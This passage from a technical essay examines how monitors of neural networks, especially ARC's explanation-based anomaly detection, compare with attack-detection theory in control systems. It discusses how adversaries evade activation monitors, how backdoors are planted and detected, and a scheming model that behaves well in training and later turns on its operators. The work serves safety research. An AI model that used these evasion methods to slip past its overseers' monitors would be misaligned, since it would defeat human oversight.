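for every possible detector and at every time. With $\kappa = 0.1$, for example, a detector with a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent detects the attack with a probability of at most 15 per cent. The condition holds if the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attacked signals from the normal ones, a standard measure of how easily a test can tell two distributions apart, never exceeds $\log\frac{1}{1-\kappa^2}$. An older definition let this divergence grow in proportion to time, so a patient detector would eventually succeed. Khazraei and colleagues'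 bound applies to the whole history, so patience doesn't help.

They prove that damaging attacks of this kind exist under two main conditions. The plant with its controller must be stable, meaning that it returns to its operating point exponentially fast after a disturbance. The plant without its controller must be unstable, meaning that the effect of a tiny push grows without limit. A rod balanced upright by a motor satisfies both. Under the attack, the images and readings describe a fictitious rod that starts very slightly away from the real one. The controller balances the fictitious rod, so nothing corrects the real one and it falls. The fictitious rod's motion soon becomes almost identical to what the real rod would have done without an attack, so the detector receives normal-looking signals.

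A good controller makes this worse, because the faster it corrects disturbances, the sooner the fictitious motion merges with normal motion and the less evidence the detector gets. If the perception network makes large errors, the attacker may have no guarantee of stealth, at least for linear plants with linear feedback, but the plant then runs badly even when nobody attacks it.

Most of the earlier theorems about stealthy attacks required linear dynamics. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, remove that requirement for attacks on sensors. Their stability condition compares two copies of the controlled system that start in different states, $X_0$ and $X'_0$, and experience the same disturbances. For some constants $M$ and $\lambda < 1$, the copies must satisfy

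$$\|X_t - X'_t\| \le M\lambda^t\,\|X_0 - X'_0\|$$

Two copies of the plant alone, by contrast, must be able to start arbitrarily close together and end up arbitrarily far apart under the same inputs. If both conditions hold, and the attacker can alter every sensor and knows the plant's equations, state and commands, then the attacker can make $\kappa$ arbitrarily small and the damage arbitrarily large. The evidence a detector gains at each step shrinks by a factor of $\lambda^2$ from one step to the next, so the total stays finite however long the attack lasts. The total is proportional to the square of the initial gap between the real and fictitious states, so an attacker can become harder to detect by starting with a smaller gap, and the only drawback is that the attack takes longer. The proof requires noise, because without any in the plant or the sensors, a detector could in theory register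 the smallest alteration.

Khazraei and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation where a neural network steered a car at 25 metres per second, using camera images and measurements of the car's heading. They set a chi-squared test and a CUSUM test to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The attack pushed the car away from the centre of its lane, but over 1,000 runs both tests raised alarms about as often as they had before the attack began. In a simulation of a balanced pendulum, the attack was easier to detect when the attacker's estimate of the pendulum's state was less accurate. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) reports stealthy attacks on a simulated drone that had to track a moving vehicle or land on it. These attacks changed the image of the landing markers outright, whereas attacks on neural networks usually add small perturbations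 to an image. They stayed stealthy because the images and the other sensor data remained consistent over time.

The detector in the 2022 theory receives the network's estimates, not its activations, but reading the activations would not obviously help. In the theory, the images depend only on the state of the plant, and the activations depend only on the images. No calculation on the activations can distinguish two histories better than the states allow, so the bound should also apply to a monitor that reads them. This inference assumes that the false images are perfect, and real forgeries might leave traces.

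The network in these examples works correctly, however. It interprets a false picture for the same reasons it would interpret a true one, so an explanation-based monitor should give it a low score. The theorems therefore show that a plant can fail while its perception network behaves normally, not that a network can behave abnormally without raising the score. They also depend on feedback over time, and a classifier that handles each photograph separately has no unstable plant to lose control of. An AI agent that acts over many steps is more similar, but someone would have to show that it meets the two stability conditions. A system that doesn't meet them could still be vulnerable, because Khazraei and colleagues prove only that the conditions are sufficient for an attack to exist.

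### Robust detection and robust classification

For single inputs without feedback, the relevant theorem is from Tramèr (2021), *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. It shows that detecting an adversarially altered image is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly, if one ignores computing time. Researchers had often assumed that detection was easier.

His detector either gives an input a label or rejects it. It is robust at distance $\rho$ around a clean input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered input within $\rho$ of $x$, either rejects it or still gives the correct label. From such a detector Tramèr constructs a classifier that withstands alterations of up to $\rho/2$. When the detector accepts an input, the classifier uses its label. When the detector rejects an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches for any accepted input $x'$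 within $\rho/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and uses the label of $x'$ instead. The search always succeeds, because the clean $x$ is itself within $\rho/2$ and the detector accepts it. Whatever $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

$$\text{distance}(x, x') \le \text{distance}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{distance}(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\rho}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2} = \rho$$

so the detector's own robustness guarantees that the label of $x'$ is correct.

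Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\rho/2$ yields a detector robust at $\rho$.

The search is too slow to run on a real neural network, so the construction can't produce a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. The construction needs no additional training data, and available evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classification more than a lack of computing power does. A claim that implies a far better classifier, even a slow one, therefore deserves suspicion.

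Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed. One, for small colour photographs, supposedly withstood attacks on 75 per cent of images at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75 per cent robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best classifier known achieved 30 per cent at that distance. Another, for handwritten digits, supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which are large enough to turn one digit into another. His main explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and that the adaptive attacks tried on the others were probably weak. Results backed by mathematical proofs of robustness matched the theorem closely. A classifier had a proven accuracy of 39 per cent, and a detector had 37 per cent for changes twice as large.

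The theorem applies to monitors that read a network's internals because it covers any detector that is a function of the input. Once the weights are fixed, the input determines every activation and every score a monitor computes from them. A monitor that reliably accepted clean images and rejected all misclassified images within some distance of them would therefore imply that a robust classifier exists, regardless of how good the monitor's explanations are.

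This gives reason to expect that such a monitor will be hard to build, but doesn't prove it impossible. Human vision suggests that robust classification is possible, and a good explanation might be the breakthrough that achieves it. The theorem also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, which replace one region of an image, doesn't obey it. It is even less clear what distance would constrain an attacker who uses a language model prompt or an input that activates a backdoor. The theorem covers only whether labels are correct, so it doesn't apply to a correct output that arises for an abnormal reason.

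### The record of earlier detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and found that attackers who knew how the detectors worked could bypass all ten. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who knew nothing about them, and properties that researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples turned out not to be. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that adversaries could also evade leading monitors of a language model's internal activations. Some monitor designs held up better than others, and evasion lowered the model's performance on a complex task, writing SQL database code.

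None of these experiments tested a monitor built on a full explanation, because nobody had one. The early detectors looked for statistical differences between altered and ordinary images, in the images themselves or in a network's features. Bailey and colleagues studied probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, and detectors that flag activations unlike those on normal data. The monitor in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closer to the original idea. It uses influence functions to estimate how much a new input and the trusted examples depend on the same parameters of the network. But it still measures similarity to trusted cases and doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does. Johnston and colleagues, whose detectors also used internal features, thought such methods might suit low-stakes uses but would probably need better detection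 and evaluation before high-stakes use.

All these monitors recorded quantities that their designers expected to differ in bad cases, but none came with an argument that those quantities covered everything that drives the behaviour. Their failures are good evidence that hidden directions are common when such an argument is missing, but much weaker evidence about monitors that have one. The loss of performance on SQL suggests that even these incomplete monitors covered part of what the model needed for difficult work, since an adversary who could move freely in unmonitored directions would have lost no performance.

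## The case that a good explanation has no such blind spot

ARC's proposed monitor would check the reasons for the good behaviour, which a probe or a distance measure does not do. If the list of reasons is complete, an adversary can keep the score low only by leaving those reasons in place, and ARC argues that the adversary then has few ways to cause harm.

### Stealing the diamond for the normal reason

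The normal reason the diamond appears on camera is a chain of steps, from its atoms staying in place in the vault to light reaching the lens. To get a low anomaly score, a robber has to keep every step intact, which means leaving the diamond in the vault. ARC therefore suggests that any action that leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason could count, by definition, as not stealing it.

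On this definition, a theft cannot have a low score. But the argument works only if the explanation contains a step that is false whenever the diamond is gone. Suppose the monitor's explanation were instead that each frame looks like the one before because pictures of a quiet room rarely change. A robber who froze the camera feed would satisfy that explanation.

These steps take place in the network's model of the vault, not in the vault itself. If a robbery leaves no trace in the network's inputs, the network will predict that the diamond is safe for the normal reason and be wrong. Similarly, in the attacks of Khazraei and colleagues, a perception network interprets a perfectly forged picture as it would a real one. ARC's argument covers a different case, where the network internally represents the theft or the tampering but its visible output does not reveal it.

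### Readings that an attacker cannot forge

A more practical version of the argument compares what the two monitors can measure. A plant's monitor has only an approximate model and noisy, partial readings, which an attacker may be able to alter. A neural network's monitor can read every activation exactly from memory, and the weights give it the exact equations that connect the activations. An attacker who controls only the input can choose which computation the network performs but cannot falsify the monitor's readings of it, and so cannot subtract the attack's effects from those readings, as a covert attack on a plant does. There is also no hidden motion, because every activation is measured.

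Measuring every activation is not enough by itself. With 4,096 activations and an ordinary distance measure, an adversary may be able to shift the behaviour by 64 standard deviations without standing out. In his 2023 talk *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC researcher Eric Neyman described two shortcomings of outlier detection on activations and argued that an explanation could fix both.

Outlier detection treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some influence the behaviour much more than others. If an explanation traces the behaviour to a single feature, the monitor can test that feature alone. If the feature follows a Gaussian distribution on trusted inputs, a threshold of 3.3 standard deviations gives a false alarm on about one trusted input in a thousand and limits the adversary to a shift of 3.3 standard deviations instead of 64.

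The other reason is that the anomaly may not be a linear function of the activations. Neyman mentions a feature formed by multiplying three activations. To see why this matters, suppose that each of the three is always +1 or −1, and that on trusted inputs their product is always +1. Four combinations satisfy this condition:

$$(+,+,+),\quad (+,-,-),\quad (-,+,-),\quad (-,-,+)$$

If they are equally common, each activation averages zero and no two are correlated. The Mahalanobis distance is then $\sqrt{3}$ for every combination, including the four whose product is −1, so a monitor that uses only this distance cannot distinguish good inputs from bad ones. They can be separated perfectly by a monitor designed to check the product.

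Neyman proposes using the explanation's features to predict how well the network performs on a new input. If the network performs well but the features do not account for it, something other than the usual reasons must have contributed, and the monitor raises an alarm. An adversary can still search for a harmful input that satisfies the explanation, but the network must then actually compute what the explanation describes, rather than only appear to.

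### What a second residual adds in control systems

Control engineers have found that a monitor that receives more signals can detect attacks that leave the usual residual at zero. In *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021), Ding, Li and colleagues start from the signals available at the control station, which are the commands it sent and the readings it received. Any attack that makes these commands and readings fit the plant's equations leaves the usual residual at zero, however engineers tune the detector. Ding and colleagues call these kernel attacks and show that replay, covert and zero-dynamics attacks are special cases.

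The usual residual has one component for each sensor, but it should cover the commands as well as the sensor readings. Ding and colleagues therefore add a second residual, with one component for each command, to check whether the controller's side of the loop behaves as designed. Together, the two residuals cover the whole space of commands and readings.

For example, a plant's reading might always be twice the command it receives. The station sends the command 5, but an attacker changes it to 8 on the way. The true reading is then 16, which the attacker replaces with 10. The station expected 10, so its residual is zero. If a device at the plant adds the command that arrived to the true reading and sends the sum to the station, the station expects 15 but receives 24.

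Ding and colleagues prove that a kernel attack can stay hidden from this design only if the attacker also changes the new signal to match, here from 24 to 15. To do that, the attacker needs access to the channel and knowledge of how the plant computes the signal. The analysis ignores noise, so small attacks may still go undetected. But it supports the argument about activations, because a monitor that reads them directly from memory has no such channel for an attacker to alter.

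The benefit can disappear if engineers compress the signals again. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems*, show that the pair of residuals completely determines the commands and readings, and vice versa. But sending both would increase traffic and give eavesdroppers useful data, so the design blends them into one signal with no more components than the plant has outputs. The blended signal detected slight attacks on the commands of a robot following another, while a standard chi-squared test missed them. But it also had blind spots. Two alterations could cancel out in it, and another type of attack could worsen the robot's control while preserving the signal's mean and covariance. In the experiment, the regular detector missed both kinds of attack, and each needed a dedicated detector with an extra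 signal.

A neural network monitor must also compress its input, reducing thousands of activations to one score. The rule that computes the score determines whether it keeps the information needed to detect an anomaly.

### How ARC's rule computes the score

A messy network may have many reasons for predicting a safe diamond, and a few of them may be bad. The monitor has no information about which ones are bad. If the operator has prepared the trusted set carefully, it may be safe to assume that the bad reasons together account for at most a small share of the network's behaviour on that set. ARC bases its rule on this assumption and calls the share ε.

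In the simplest case, the reasons do not overlap. Reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the behaviour on the trusted set, and the shares add up to 1. The rule then has three steps.

1. List the reasons and their shares.
2. Keep every subset of reasons whose shares add up to at least $1-\varepsilon$. ARC calls such a subset "plausibly good", because the reasons it leaves out are rare enough to be the bad ones.
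3. For a new input $x$, find the plausibly good subset that explains the least of the behaviour.

If reason $k$ accounts for a share $a_k(x)$ of the behaviour on the new input, the explained part is

$$\min_{S}\; \sum_{k \in S} a_k(x), \qquad \text{where } S \text{ must satisfy } \sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The anomaly score can be one minus this number. Because the rule takes the minimum, the monitor treats behaviour as abnormal if even one plausible list of good reasons fails to explain it.

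Suppose there are four reasons with shares 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001. The first three are innocent and the last is tampering.

| ε | Subsets that the rule keeps | Input due to tampering | Input due to the third reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | All four reasons; the first three | Flagged | Passes |
| 0.0005 | All four reasons only | Passes | Passes |
| 0.1 | Every subset that contains the first two | Flagged | Flagged |

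At ε = 0.002, the first three reasons explain 0.999 of the behaviour, which is enough for a plausibly good subset. If the diamond appears on an input only because of tampering, this subset explains none of the behaviour, so the input scores 1. Without the third reason the total would be 0.901, which is too low, so both subsets contain that reason, and inputs where it causes the behaviour pass. If the first reason accounts for 70 per cent of the behaviour on an input and tampering accounts for 30 per cent, the input scores 0.3.

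At ε = 0.0005, even tampering is too common to leave out, and the monitor accepts it as normal. At ε = 0.1, the first two reasons are enough, so the monitor also flags the third, causing false alarms on 9.9 per cent of ordinary inputs.

Any ε from 0.001 up to just under 0.099 gives the right answers here. The range is wide because the rarest innocent reason is 99 times as common as tampering. ARC describes a case where there is no such gap. If a billion different mechanisms contribute equally to the diamond's stable appearance and ε is one in a billion, the rule cannot distinguish any one of them from tampering.

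ARC regards false alarms on ordinary inputs as mild and manageable. The operator can choose a smaller ε, or have the AI propose plans whose reasons are about as varied as those in the trusted set. A smaller ε works only if the bad reasons are rarer still. When reasons don't overlap, the false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs is the combined share of all innocent reasons that each have a share of at most ε. A thousand innocent reasons with a share of 0.0001 each would therefore cause false alarms on 10 per cent of ordinary inputs at ε = 0.002. Nobody can yet say whether real networks have that many rare reasons.

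### What the rule needs in order to work

The explanation has to be complete, but some omissions matter more than others. If it omits a whole mechanism, no subset of the explanation accounts for the behaviour that mechanism produces, so the monitor flags the behaviour. This catches a bad mechanism and raises a false alarm for an innocent one. Leaving a step unexplained is more dangerous. For example, the explanation might begin with "this part of the network signals that a diamond is present" but omit what normally causes the signal. An input that triggers the signal in an unusual way then satisfies every later step. The score doesn't cover something that drives the behaviour, and the earlier algebra showed that a hidden change must exist in that case.

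The trusted data must be nearly free of the bad behaviour. In the example, if tampering accounted for 0.3 per cent of the trusted behaviour instead of 0.1 per cent, it would pass at ε = 0.002. The operator could raise ε, but only after learning about the contamination, and more of the innocent reasons might then fall below it.

The family of subsets also needs restricting. ARC wants the choice of a subset to resemble picking terms from a sum, and warns against a family so flexible that the rule can label individual cases good or bad arbitrarily. Suppose the trusted set holds a million inputs and the family allows "all the usual reasons, except on inputs that look exactly like the one being tested". That subset leaves at most about a millionth of the trusted behaviour unexplained, so it counts as plausibly good, but it fails to explain the input being tested. The family would contain such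 a subset for any input, so the rule would flag everything.

A family that is too coarse fails in the opposite way. If the explanation groups the third reason and tampering as "other causes", with a joint share of 0.1, the rule at ε = 0.002 can't leave out one without the other, and tampering passes. The terms have to separate good mechanisms from bad ones without also separating one harmless input from the next. ARC has no general method for finding such terms.

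### False alarms on harmless novelty

The rule has more serious trouble with situations unlike any in the trusted set. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, gives an example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots them down before the diamond leaves the vault. The diamond is safe and the cameras show this accurately, but no trusted case involved nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could include this defence among the usual reasons while excluding camera tampering.

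Matolcsi's former colleagues agree that such outlandish cases would cause false alarms, but he expects them in much more ordinary cases too, such as when a robber uses a slightly different drill. He adds that this disagreement may not be meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms one could count. He also suspects that no training set can be both diverse enough to cover harmless novelty and clean enough to contain no misbehaviour. Defining the usual reason narrowly causes more false alarms, and he worries that a broad definition would include a scheming AI whose good and bad acts serve the same goal.

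To avoid arguments about what counts as an anomaly, ARC often studies a simpler problem called safe distillation. A slow AI model is trustworthy, a fast one may not be, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The monitor has to detect such cases in about the time the fast model takes. Matolcsi is pessimistic about finding a way to do this, even with "anomaly" precisely defined. If the fast model is a strong chess network and the slow one searches every possible continuation of the game, he cannot imagine how to match the network's activations with parts of the search.

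How much the false alarms matter depends on the monitor's purpose. ARC notes that if the aim is to catch a model that behaves well in training and turns against its operators later, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people examine it. But if an operator wants the AI to find new ways to defend the diamond, the monitor must not flag the good ones.

For that purpose, ARC proposed using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both give normal readings when nobody tries to steal the diamond, when the AI stops a thief, and when a thief tampers with both sensors. In the first two cases, the nearest common cause of the two readings is that the diamond is safe. In the third, it is the thief's actions. ARC wants the monitor to check the nearest common cause and disregard how the diamond came to be safe.

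Under the modified rule, a plausibly good subset must still explain at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted set, but it must now also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among the subsets that meet both conditions, the monitor still picks the one that explains the least of the agreement.

- If the AI stopped a thief, the subset must contain the link from the AI's defence to the diamond's safety, or it could not explain the individual readings. It must also contain the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors, because that link accounts for nearly all the agreement on the trusted set. The subset therefore explains the agreement, and the monitor raises no alarm.
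- If a thief tampered with both sensors, the subset can contain the links from the tampering to each reading but leave out the link from the tampering to their agreement, which matters very little on the trusted set. The agreement is then unexplained, and the monitor raises an alarm.

ARC thought this might work for simple kinds of explanation, but in 2022 it mostly set the idea aside until it had settled in detail how explanations and attributions work. Matolcsi describes a later proposal to remove parts of the AI's plan and check whether the sensors begin to disagree. He reports that ARC never worked out concretely how to do this.

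The two-sensor rule also misses an attack that the original, stricter rule can catch. Suppose the network sometimes mistakes a glass copy for the diamond, and this error accounts for 0.1 per cent of the trusted behaviour. At ε = 0.002, the original rule can leave the error out of the explanation, so it flags the robbery when a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy. Under the two-sensor rule, the error is another way for the network to conclude that the diamond is safe. That conclusion explains why the predicted readings agree, so the rule does not flag the robbery.

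Other ways of reducing false alarms have similar drawbacks. If the operator tolerates scores up to 0.5, tampering can account for half of the behaviour without raising an alarm. Adding unusual cases to the trusted set makes it harder to keep the set clean. The argument that a theft cannot happen for the normal reason is strongest when "normal" is defined narrowly, but a narrow definition is also the most likely to make the monitor unusable because of false alarms.

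### How far the search for explanations has come

This argument assumes that we can find an explanation of the network. In 2022, ARC thought there was a good chance that neither its own plan nor any other could find explanations for large networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how the group changed course in 2025. ARC now judges an explanation by whether someone can use it to predict a network's average output at least as well as they could by running the network on random inputs.

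For example, suppose a program counts an AI's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. Someone who knew from the structure of the network and the program that the conditions were independent could multiply the probabilities and get $10^{-18}$. Estimating the individual probabilities takes about three million trial runs, whereas observing one catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$ runs.

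ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, about as large as the network or smaller, that lets an algorithm match the accuracy of $N$ random runs in about the time those runs would take. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of the term but illustrates it with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average output as close to 1. If the network's structure gave no reason to expect the same output elsewhere, a mechanistic method would count only those hundred inputs.

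The explanation might be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. ARC also has to find it, so a second version of the conjecture is that an algorithm can build the explanation alongside training, using about as much additional compute as the training itself.

By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that competed with sampling on some mathematical problems, such as estimating the size of the intersection of randomly chosen half-spaces. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presented a method for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. For a fixed number of layers of width $n$, it is in theory about $n$ times as fast as sampling at the same accuracy, if the width and the required accuracy are high enough.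 In tests with four hidden layers of width 256, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling.

The method also did well on rare events. With about as much computation as $N$ random runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ with an error below 30 per cent. The random runs themselves would usually not produce such an event even once. A safety monitor would need this ability because the behaviour that matters most may never occur during testing.

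However, these networks were untrained. The method assumes that activations are roughly Gaussian and then corrects for the simplest deviations. Training can make much more complicated deviations important, and ARC says the method would need more guidance about which ones to track. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the remaining step, from untrained to trained networks, to be much harder. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the result, nevertheless conjectures that mechanistic methods can match any estimation procedure if they have a record of the training. If so, it would be possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

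Even small trained networks are hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remain uninterpreted, whereas the language models that Johnston and colleagues monitored have billions. *AlgZoo* also defines an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of a network's loss, the quantity that training minimises, which is an average over many inputs. The scoring rule also requires an account of how much each reason contributed on one particular input, and Matolcsi writes that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm for this.

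Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 to work on finding explanations and using them to detect misaligned AI. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls the project "an ambitious bet" and says he is excited about its chances.

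## Who the attacker is and what it controls

The stealth theorems describe an attacker who breaks into a working plant. A neural network can face three adversaries: an outsider who chooses its inputs, a saboteur who shaped its weights before the defender received it, and the network itself, if training gave it aims that conflict with those of its users. Each controls something different, so the theorems apply to them to different degrees.

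### An outsider who chooses the inputs

Someone who types a prompt or puts a sticker on a road sign can influence what the network computes but cannot change the network. The nearest counterpart in control systems is an attacker who has taken over an actuator. Pasqualetti and colleagues model attacks as unknown signals added to an otherwise unchanged plant. Some disturb the plant's state and others corrupt its measurements. An attacker who controls only the network's input can do the equivalent of disturbing the state, but cannot corrupt the measurements of a monitor that reads activations from memory.

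This rules out most of the familiar attacks. Pasqualetti and colleagues list four that their model covers: false readings of the form $Hc$, replay attacks, covert attacks, and false data that hides an unstable motion of the plant. All four alter the measurements. The outsider can still use the equivalent of a zero-dynamics attack, an input whose effects cancel in everything the monitor measures, and can also keep any change in the score within its ordinary variation.

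The control-systems theorems assume that the attacker knows the model, which can hold for neural networks because anyone can download an open model's weights and compute every activation. The theorems also assume few sensors and mostly linear dynamics, which does not hold for neural networks. Finally, they rely on the plant's starting state being hidden from the monitor, but a network that processes a single input has no hidden starting state, and the monitor can read the input. When the attacker is an outsider, the theorems can therefore guide the search for a weakness but don't prove that one exists.

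### A saboteur who shaped the weights

An attacker who supplies the network, or part of its training data, can build in the misbehaviour beforehand. The counterpart in a control system is an attacker who has altered the plant. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) distinguishes additive attacks, which add a signal to the commands or readings, from multiplicative attacks, in which the disturbance depends on the commands and readings. For example, a valve that always lets through one extra litre is an additive disturbance, and one that lets through 20 per cent too much is multiplicative. A multiplicative attack can change the system's dynamics so that a disturbance that used to fade begins to grow.

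Security researchers rarely use the term "multiplicative attack", although many of the attacks they design fit it. In *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bulusu (2025) lists manipulation of the physical model as one of four gaps in the field and warns that detectors that compare sensors may miss attacks on the dynamics. One of Li and colleagues' dedicated detectors was for multiplicative attacks, and it ran for only 5 seconds out of every 25.

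The stealth theorems can accommodate an altered plant. If the attacker changes the matrix $A$ to $A'$, this adds $(A'-A)x_k$ to the state at every step, just as an added signal would, so the criterion for undetectable attacks still applies. But the criterion assumes that the monitor has a model of the plant from before the alteration. A defender who receives a sabotaged network usually has no earlier version and has to derive the explanation from the sabotaged weights. With the original network, the defender could simply compare the two networks' outputs on every input.

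### The backdoor game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this situation as a game between an attacker and a defender. The original and sabotaged functions both output 0 or 1 and come from the same class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all networks of a given design.

1. The defender commits to a detection strategy. The attacker, who knows the strategy, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$.
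2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker learns the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share η of all inputs:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big) \le \eta, \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender gets a full description of the function and can run it on further random inputs, but must then say whether the one input in question is the trigger.

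A defender who guesses wins half the time. The attacker is assumed to know the defender's strategy, which is a stricter rule than is common in practice. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a survey of papers from nine conferences, found that only about 58 per cent of proposed backdoor defences considered an adaptive attacker. The defender sees the input because cryptographers had shown in 2022 how to plant backdoors that no efficient defender can find by examining the network alone.

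The outcome depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. For example, the rules "answer 1 if the number is at least $t$, and 0 otherwise", with one rule for each $t$, have VC dimension 1. A single number can get either answer, but no rule gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

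If the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that they can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC} \cdot \eta)\right)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". This tends to 1 exactly when $\eta = o(1/\text{VC})$, meaning that η becomes negligible compared with 1/VC. Christiano and colleagues' proof also gives the constants. The best defender's chance of failure lies between $\frac{1}{2}(\text{VC}-1)\eta$ and $15 \cdot \text{VC} \cdot \eta$, and never needs to exceed one half.

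With a VC dimension of 1,000 and η = 10⁻⁶, the defender's chance of failure is between 0.0005 and 0.015. With η = 10⁻³, the attacker can raise it to at least 0.4995, which leaves the defender little or no better off than guessing. To do so, the attacker uses 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, splits nearly all the probability equally among 999 of them, and picks the original labels at random. The backdoor reverses the trigger's label, which produces another random set of labels that looks no different from the original.

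### Recovering the original by majority vote

When η is small enough, the defender can win by predicting the original function's output on the input. If the prediction differs from the output of the function they received, the input is probably the trigger.

To make the prediction, the defender runs the received function on $m-1$ random inputs and applies a learning algorithm to the answers. A classical theorem guarantees that there is an algorithm whose prediction for a new random input is wrong with probability at most VC/$m$. If the received function is the backdoored one, the probability that at least one of the answers is corrupted is at most $(m-1)\eta$. Increasing $m$ therefore lowers the bound on prediction error but raises the bound on the probability of corruption. Christiano and colleagues set $m$ to about $1/(5\eta)$, which keeps the probability of corruption below one fifth.

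The defender then repeats the procedure $r$ times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. The majority is right if the corruption and the learning algorithm's errors each affect less than a quarter of the votes. The corruption is independent from one sample to the next, so it affects a quarter or more of the votes with probability at most $e^{-r/200}$, which is below one in a thousand with about 1,400 votes. The learning algorithm's errors may not be independent, because some inputs are hard to predict from any sample. But their average rate is at most VC/$m$, so they affect a quarter or more of the votes with probability at most 4VC/$m$.

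In the example with VC = 1,000 and η = 10⁻⁶, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs. The defender has at most about a 2 per cent chance of missing the trigger and at most a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on the original function. The average of these two bounds is the 0.015 given above.

The vote reconstructs the healthy model that a plant's operator would have had from the start. The vote requires no explanation of how the function works, so it provides little evidence about whether an explanation-based monitor would succeed.

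### Why the trigger has to be random

The bound VC/$m$ holds on average over inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, so it covers a random trigger. But an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input on which the prediction fails.

No cleverer strategy can solve this problem in general. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose the attacker picks a random trigger first. It can then choose an original function that answers 1 only on the trigger, and a backdoored function that answers 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender receives a function with one special input, along with an unrelated input on which the function almost certainly answers 0. The defender cannot tell the two cases apart and can only guess whether the function is backdoored.

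With inputs of 30 bits, these two functions disagree on about two inputs in a billion, and the VC dimension of the class is 1. The defender's chance of failure would be at most about 3 in 100 million in the original game, but here it is one half. The attacker has in effect removed an existing backdoor instead of inserting one, which is why the rules require the original function to be chosen before the trigger is drawn.

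An outsider always chooses the input but can sometimes be defended against. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which the attacker does not control the distribution, the correct answers or the defender's training. The attacker sends a batch of chosen inputs. The defender must either make few errors on the batch or recognise that it is not an ordinary one, and must let ordinary batches pass. For tasks of bounded VC dimension, such a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Defence fails in the backdoor game because the attacker chooses both functions as well as the input.

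Głuch and colleagues also use cryptography to construct a task on which an attacker can fool every efficient defender with ordinary-looking inputs, while using less computation than the defender. They note that standard learning bounds explain little about neural networks, whose function classes are very rich.

### When computing time is limited

The learning algorithm in the voting proof takes exponential time. If a class can be learned in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, the defender can use that faster algorithm instead. Any class that can be learned efficiently can therefore be defended efficiently. The converse doesn't hold, at least in an idealised model of computation where programs can consult a random function. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a class that can't be learned efficiently but is trivial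 to defend. Any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the original.

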